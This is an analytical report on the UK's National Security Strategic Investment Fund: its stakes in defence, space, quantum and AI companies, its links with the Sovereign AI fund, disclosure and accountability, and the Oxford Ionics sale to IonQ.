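AI companies are a minority of NSSIF's known direct stakes, and more of the stakes are in companies that make hardware for drones, aerospace and space. In May 2025 NSSIF called itself "an existing investor" in the drone maker TEKEVER, according to sUAS News' *TEKEVER confirmed as Europe’s newest unicorn as it invests £400M* (2025). The NATO Innovation Fund (2025) invested alongside NSSIF in Kraken, which makes uncrewed boats. In July 2026 NSSIF joined a $40m Series A, led by Blossom Capital, for Greenjets, which makes propulsion systems and is developing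 a low-cost drone interceptor for the Ministry of Defence. In space, NSSIF calls the debris-removal company ClearSpace a portfolio company and took part in a £3m round for Optera, whose sensors track objects in orbit. It has also publicised fundraising by the radar-satellite operator ICEYE and by Archangel Lightworks, which makes laser communications equipment, so it probably holds shares in both. NSSIF has 16 confirmed or probable direct stakes in total, including Riverlane, Nu Quantum, Delta.g, ORCA, the four companies covered earlier and Agon, a defence firm it backed in November 2026. AI is the main product of only three: Refute, Mutable Tactics and Agon. Many of the others use AI, and TEKEVER describes its drones as "AI-centric", so a looser definition would give a much higher count.

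Quantum Motion could bring the total to 17. The UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* (2026) states that NSSIF "first backed" the company in 2020. This is much better evidence than an investor database, but "backed" doesn't necessarily mean that NSSIF bought shares.

### No known stake in AI testing

NSSIF names "AI security and assurance" among its priorities, but none of its publicly reported direct stakes appears to be in a company that mainly tests or secures AI models. Duality comes closest, but its software protects the data used in a calculation and doesn't check whether an AI model is reliable or safe. NSSIF's site also lists an article called *Assessing AI Models*, but searches didn't find the article itself, and its title doesn't suggest an investment.

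NSSIF has some indirect exposure. NSSIF's *Osney Capital closes £60m oversubscribed debut fund, strengthening UK cyber innovation* lists AI security among the areas in which Osney has invested. According to a UK government case study, Advai, a British company that stress-tests AI systems, received its early support from the Defence and Security Accelerator, a separate government body, so its defence origins are not evidence of NSSIF exposure.

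NSSIF says it names "many" of its companies, not all, so it could have an unpublished stake in this field. It may also see less need to invest because other parts of government are active here. By June 2026, the UK government had set up an AI Assurance Innovation Fund and a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory.

### NSSIF and the Sovereign AI fund

The government launched a second venture fund, Sovereign AI, in April 2026. It invests only in AI, but a company doesn't need a security or defence use to qualify. NSSIF instead looks for technologies that might meet the needs of security and defence bodies, and AI is one of several. According to EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* (2026), Sovereign AI's first three investments were in Callosum, which is developing AI infrastructure; Ineffable Intelligence, which works on algorithms that learn for themselves;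 and Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs.

| | NSSIF | Sovereign AI |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Up to £330m by 2029-30 | £500m |
| Scope | Dual-use technology, including AI, quantum and space | AI companies of strategic importance to the UK |
| Usual investment | Minority stake at seed or Series A | £1m to £10m |
| Other support | Work programmes, access to security and defence users | Supercomputer time, visas, help with datasets and laboratories |

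The two funds overlap in AI for defence, where they plan to work together, and in AI assurance, which Sovereign AI lists among its focus areas. Their first joint investment was in Agon, which develops autonomous defence systems. The Cabinet Office announced the investment on 23 November in *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026). Agon raised a $70m Series A at a $450m valuation, according to Wraight's *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal* (2026), but the government did not disclose its share.

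Sovereign AI's usual investment range gives a rough idea of how much it put in. The round was worth about £54m, so a £10m investment would have made up 19% of it and bought about 3% of Agon. An upper limit for NSSIF's investment is harder to estimate, because the £60m that the government planned for NSSIF's direct investments in 2026-27 is more than the whole round. Agon's next shareholder list at Companies House may show each fund's stake, if the two funds hold their shares under different names.

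## What the government links amount to and how to judge them

A company that calls itself government-backed may mean that NSSIF owns some of its shares, that a public body has bought its product, that NSSIF has paid it to adapt the product in a work programme, or just that NSSIF has introduced it to officials. A share purchase shows that NSSIF expected the company to be useful and to make money, but only a sale shows that a government user wanted the product enough to pay for it. In a work programme, the user is still finding out whether the product helps, and an introduction may not lead to anything further.

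Riverlane has government links beyond NSSIF's shareholding. It has had a public customer since 2021, when the National Quantum Computing Centre (NQCC) gave it the centre's first contract for quantum software, according to the University of Cambridge's *An operating system for quantum computers*. The university isn't neutral about its own spin-out, but anyone can check the customer and year it names. The NQCC is a civilian laboratory, so the contract isn't evidence of defence use. Riverlane's grant-funded work under the government's Quantum Missions Pilot, described in its *Scaling Quantum Error Correction on Real Systems* (2026), is another link.

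NSSIF also has a case study, *Building an operating system to assist companies implement practical quantum error correction*, that is almost certainly about Riverlane and may describe a work programme. A case study doesn't establish that NSSIF owns shares in the company, though, since its supply-chain study almost certainly covers Altana, where it has no known stake.

### What the companies say about government

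In an interview with NSSIF, ORCA's chief executive, Richard Murray, says the fund "opened doors" to defence users. He also says the Ministry of Defence's purchase of an ORCA system in 2022 "led to nine additional global deployments". He doesn't say that NSSIF arranged the purchase, so his account is not grounds for attributing those deployments to NSSIF's support.

The 2022 sale probably happened, since NSSIF published the interview and is unlikely to have let a company invent a sale to another part of government. Murray's claim that the sale "led to" later business is much weaker. ORCA had installed 11 systems in all, so he is crediting one purchase with nearly all of the company's later sales, and some of those customers would presumably have bought anyway.

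Nu Quantum made a more general claim, that having the government as first buyer reassures the markets. It was answering a question about the government's £2bn quantum commitment, not reporting an order. The argument may apply to Nu Quantum itself, since it has a project with the NQCC and had already raised $60m in December 2025, but private investors may have cared more about the technology.

Duality makes the boldest claim about current use but gives the least detail. Its chief executive, Alon Kaufman, said in NSSIF's July 2026 announcement that the company was moving "into production to support the missions of government departments". Production normally means real work rather than a trial. But neither Kaufman nor NSSIF named a department, a contract or an amount, and Kaufman didn't say the departments were British.

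| Company | Claimed link | Support for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Riverlane | Customer: NQCC, 2021 | University of Cambridge, which has an interest |
| ORCA | Customer: Ministry of Defence, 2022 | Company statement on NSSIF's site |
| ORCA | Introductions to defence users | Company statement on NSSIF's site |
| Nu Quantum | Government as first buyer | General opinion, plus a reported NQCC project |
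| Duality | Customer: unnamed departments | Company and NSSIF statements without details |
| Altana | Work programme, then an £8m contract | Competitive tender and an independent evaluation |

A contract notice would be better evidence than any company statement. Public bodies must publish tenders above a certain value on the government's Find a Tender service. ORCA and Duality don't point to a notice, but this is weak evidence that they have no government contracts, because small contracts fall below the threshold and the law lets departments withhold notices on national security grounds.

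### What stays private

Members of Parliament have had little success finding out the size of individual stakes. In November 2025 one asked for the average value of an NSSIF award to a small defence company. Narayan replied that the fund invests "on a range of cheque sizes" and gave no average. In March 2026 Narayan was asked how much NSSIF had distributed since 5 July 2024 and gave the £8.6m of direct investment for 2024-25. That financial year began three months before the period in the question, and the figure excludes money invested through venture funds and everything since April 2025.

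NSSIF also doesn't publish what rights come with its shares. These can include the right to appoint a director, send an observer to board meetings, see regular financial reports or veto certain decisions. Shareholders usually settle such rights in a private agreement, although some appear in the articles of association, the rulebook that British companies must file at Companies House.

The government can be more open than this. It holds a special share in the satellite operator OneWeb, and DSIT's accounts list the company decisions that need government consent, including moving the headquarters, changing technical standards and selling anything for defence use. DSIT also discloses that the government is represented on the board of OneWeb's parent, Eutelsat, and owns 10.89% of it. That holding was worth £174.6m in March 2026, almost twice as much as the private-sector shares held by BTI, the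 NESTA Trust and UKRI combined, so it's not surprising that DSIT says more about it.

Secrecy is easiest to defend when it covers how security bodies use a product. If an intelligence agency relied on a particular encryption system, confirming that would tell an adversary what to attack and make the supplier a target. Secrecy also has a commercial justification, because publishing what NSSIF paid for a stake in one company could weaken its position when it negotiates with the next.

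The commercial argument against publishing the cost of each stake seems weak for British companies, because people can generally find that figure at Companies House already. NSSIF's lack of disclosure matters more for companies with foreign parents, because Companies House may not have the figure.

The case for more disclosure is that outsiders can't tell whether the fund chooses well, and will struggle to spot conflicts of interest, without the cost and sale price of each stake. A yearly list of direct holdings with those figures would solve most of these problems. NSSIF could leave out a company for a specific security reason, and it wouldn't have to reveal anything about classified use.

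### Who answers for the money

In its accounting officer system statement, DSIT (2026) lists BTI, the company that holds NSSIF's direct stakes, as an executive non-departmental public body. Each body of this kind has its own board and an accounting officer who is formally responsible to Parliament for its funds. A DSIT sponsor team monitors the body's performance. DSIT's permanent secretary, Emran Mian, remains ultimately responsible in most cases, while ministers answer for policy. The National Audit Office audits public accounts and can investigate whether a body gives value for money.

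This is a normal arrangement, but BTI doesn't fit it well. DSIT describes the boards of these bodies as independent, but Endole's records show that three of BTI's four directors were civil servants until October 2025. DSIT also says that sponsorship of these bodies varies greatly with their size and scope, and gives BTI as its example of a small organisation that receives "minimal funding". That description already looks out of date, because DSIT plans to give BTI £60m in 2026-27.

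The extra money may not bring much extra scrutiny. DSIT's top tier of major projects starts at £500m for arm's length bodies, so NSSIF's budget of up to £330m over four years wouldn't qualify on size alone, though the department can add anything it considers high-risk. There appears to be no published National Audit Office value-for-money report or select committee inquiry devoted to NSSIF. Most of the visible scrutiny so far has come from annual accounts and written questions.

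### Oxford Ionics: did a stake keep the company British?

Politicians often justify public investment in strategic companies as a way to keep technology in the country. Oxford Ionics is a good test of whether it does. The company builds quantum computers from trapped ions (charged atoms held in place by electric fields) and controls the ions with electronics built into silicon chips.

The Quantum Insider's *Oxford Ionics Secures £2 Million in Funding* reports that the money came from NSSIF. Tech.eu's investment database entry *Oxford Ionics* lists NSSIF as the only investor in a €2.3m round in August 2023, presumably the same money. A direct link is therefore close to certain, but a direct stake is not quite confirmed, because the database classes the round as "Other", which could cover a loan that later converts into shares.

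In June 2025 the American quantum computing company IonQ agreed to buy Oxford Ionics for $1.08bn, according to Menon (2025), in *IonQ ordered to keep key parts of Oxford Ionics in UK*. Neither NSSIF nor DSIT appears to have reported a return from the sale. But BTI made a £15.9m gain in 2025-26 by selling an investment that DSIT doesn't name, and Oxford Ionics is a strong candidate for three reasons:

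- The timing fits, since IonQ was ready to complete the purchase in September 2025.
- The notes to DSIT's accounts show that its group disposed of £20m of private-sector shares that year, only about £1m of them in unlisted companies. The rest must have been in listed companies by the time of sale. IonQ is listed in New York, so this is what one would expect if BTI accepted IonQ shares as payment and then sold them.
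- The sums are plausible. A £2m investment and a £15.9m gain add up to £17.9m, or about 2.2% of a purchase price of roughly £800m. To get 2.2% for £2m, NSSIF would have had to invest at a valuation of £90m or less, which is reasonable for a company that had raised €34m in January 2023.

If this is right, NSSIF made about nine times its money. BTI could still have sold something else. The last shareholder list Oxford Ionics filed before the takeover should show whether BTI held shares in it.

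A holding of about 2% could not by itself have stopped the sale. The buyer of a private company buys shares from their owners, and companies with venture investors usually have a "drag-along" clause that lets an agreed majority force everyone else to sell on the same terms. Even without such a clause, an investor generally needs more than 25% of the votes to block a company's most important resolutions. NSSIF could have stopped the sale only with a contractual veto, and there is no public sign that it had one. It may not have wanted to stop the sale either, because it has financial goals and IonQ was offering a high price.

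### What the National Security and Investment Act adds

The government's real power over the sale came from the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which applies whether or not the government owns shares in the company. In sensitive sectors, including quantum technology and AI, a buyer must notify the government before its holding passes 25% or certain higher levels. The government can then clear the deal, attach conditions or block it. A notifiable deal completed without approval is void.

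The UK government's *Acquisition of Oxford Ionics Limited by IonQ Inc* (2025) sets out the conditions imposed on 11 September. IonQ and Oxford Ionics must keep current and future generations of the trapped-ion hardware in the UK, so that independent assessors can test it for government programmes. They must also keep the company's science, engineering and infrastructure functions there, including qualified staff, intangible assets and manufacturing capacity. The published notice gives no end date, minimum number of staff or level of research spending, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether IonQ is complying.

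A day later, IonQ (2025) announced that it had clearance and that "all deal conditionality has been satisfied", meaning the steps needed before the purchase could go through. The government's conditions still apply after the purchase.

Morgan Lewis' *UK Set to Review Acquisition of Quantum Startup on National Security Grounds* (2025) quotes Leonidas Theodosiou, a partner at the law firm, who expected officials to examine the risk that the company's intellectual property would move to the US or become subject to American export controls. The conditions address the first risk, at least in part, but the notice doesn't mention export controls, so the US government might still be able to restrict who can use technology that is physically in Oxfordshire.

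So the government used the Act to keep the work in Britain, while ownership went to the US. NSSIF's investment may have helped officials understand the company, but the government could have imposed the same conditions without it. CMS's *Navigating UK investment screening rules amidst wave of investment in quantum technologies* describes a similar case from December 2025, when the government attached conditions to the purchase of Oxford Nanoscience by an American-owned buyer. Oxford Nanoscience makes refrigerators for quantum computers, and NSSIF has no known stake in it.

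An order can also give the government rights that a small shareholder might not get. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) describes a case in which the parties had to appoint a government observer to the board of a subsidiary that did sensitive work.

The Act is much less useful when there is no acquisition to review. It gives ministers no general power to make a British company build its next factory in Britain, and several quantum companies have chosen to expand abroad.

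### Is the money too small or too slow?

In *A New National Purpose* (2025), a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, Mökander, Ward-Jackson and colleagues blame this drift abroad on a shortage of high-risk capital and weak demand from British government and industry. Besides the sale of Oxford Ionics, they cite PsiQuantum, a Bristol spin-out now expanding mainly in the US, and Universal Quantum, which set up a Hamburg office to win a large German contract. They calculate that the UK's largest funding announcements for quantum hardware projects have been a tenth the size of those in France and Australia. They want the government to make a few large bets, and to spend £200m on two or three procurement competitions open only to UK-based quantum companies.

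One of the paper's authors is a Richard Murray, apparently the chief executive of ORCA, a UK-based quantum company that could enter those competitions. This is a reason to want independent support for the proposed remedy, though it doesn't make the comparisons with other countries wrong. The paper's executive summary doesn't mention NSSIF. It criticises quantum policy as a whole and calls for more investment from the British Business Bank and the National Wealth Fund.

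The government has accepted much of the argument. In June 2026 it said it was "significantly increasing annual funding" for NSSIF, and it had already launched the £500m Sovereign AI fund. DSIT also points to a commitment to buy useful, large-scale quantum computers by the early 2030s, backed by £2bn. The British Business Bank increased its direct investments from £290m in October 2025 to over £600m by mid-2026, in more than 50 companies, and aims to invest over £400m a year.

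This is a fairly good reply on size, though most of the new money is outside NSSIF. The £60m planned for NSSIF's direct stakes in 2026-27 is 15% of the bank's annual target, and NSSIF's entire four-year budget is less than half of what IonQ agreed to pay for Oxford Ionics. NSSIF can help a company get started, but it can't offer founders a serious alternative to a billion-dollar sale. Larger investors such as the bank would have to do that, but the bank has so far invested only about £12m per company, which is too little.

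The reply is weaker on speed. Many of these commitments are plans for later years, and the Starmer government, which made them, left office in 2026. NSSIF has also struggled to spend a much smaller budget. BTI left about a quarter of its £20m unspent in 2025-26 and now has to invest three times as much in a single year.
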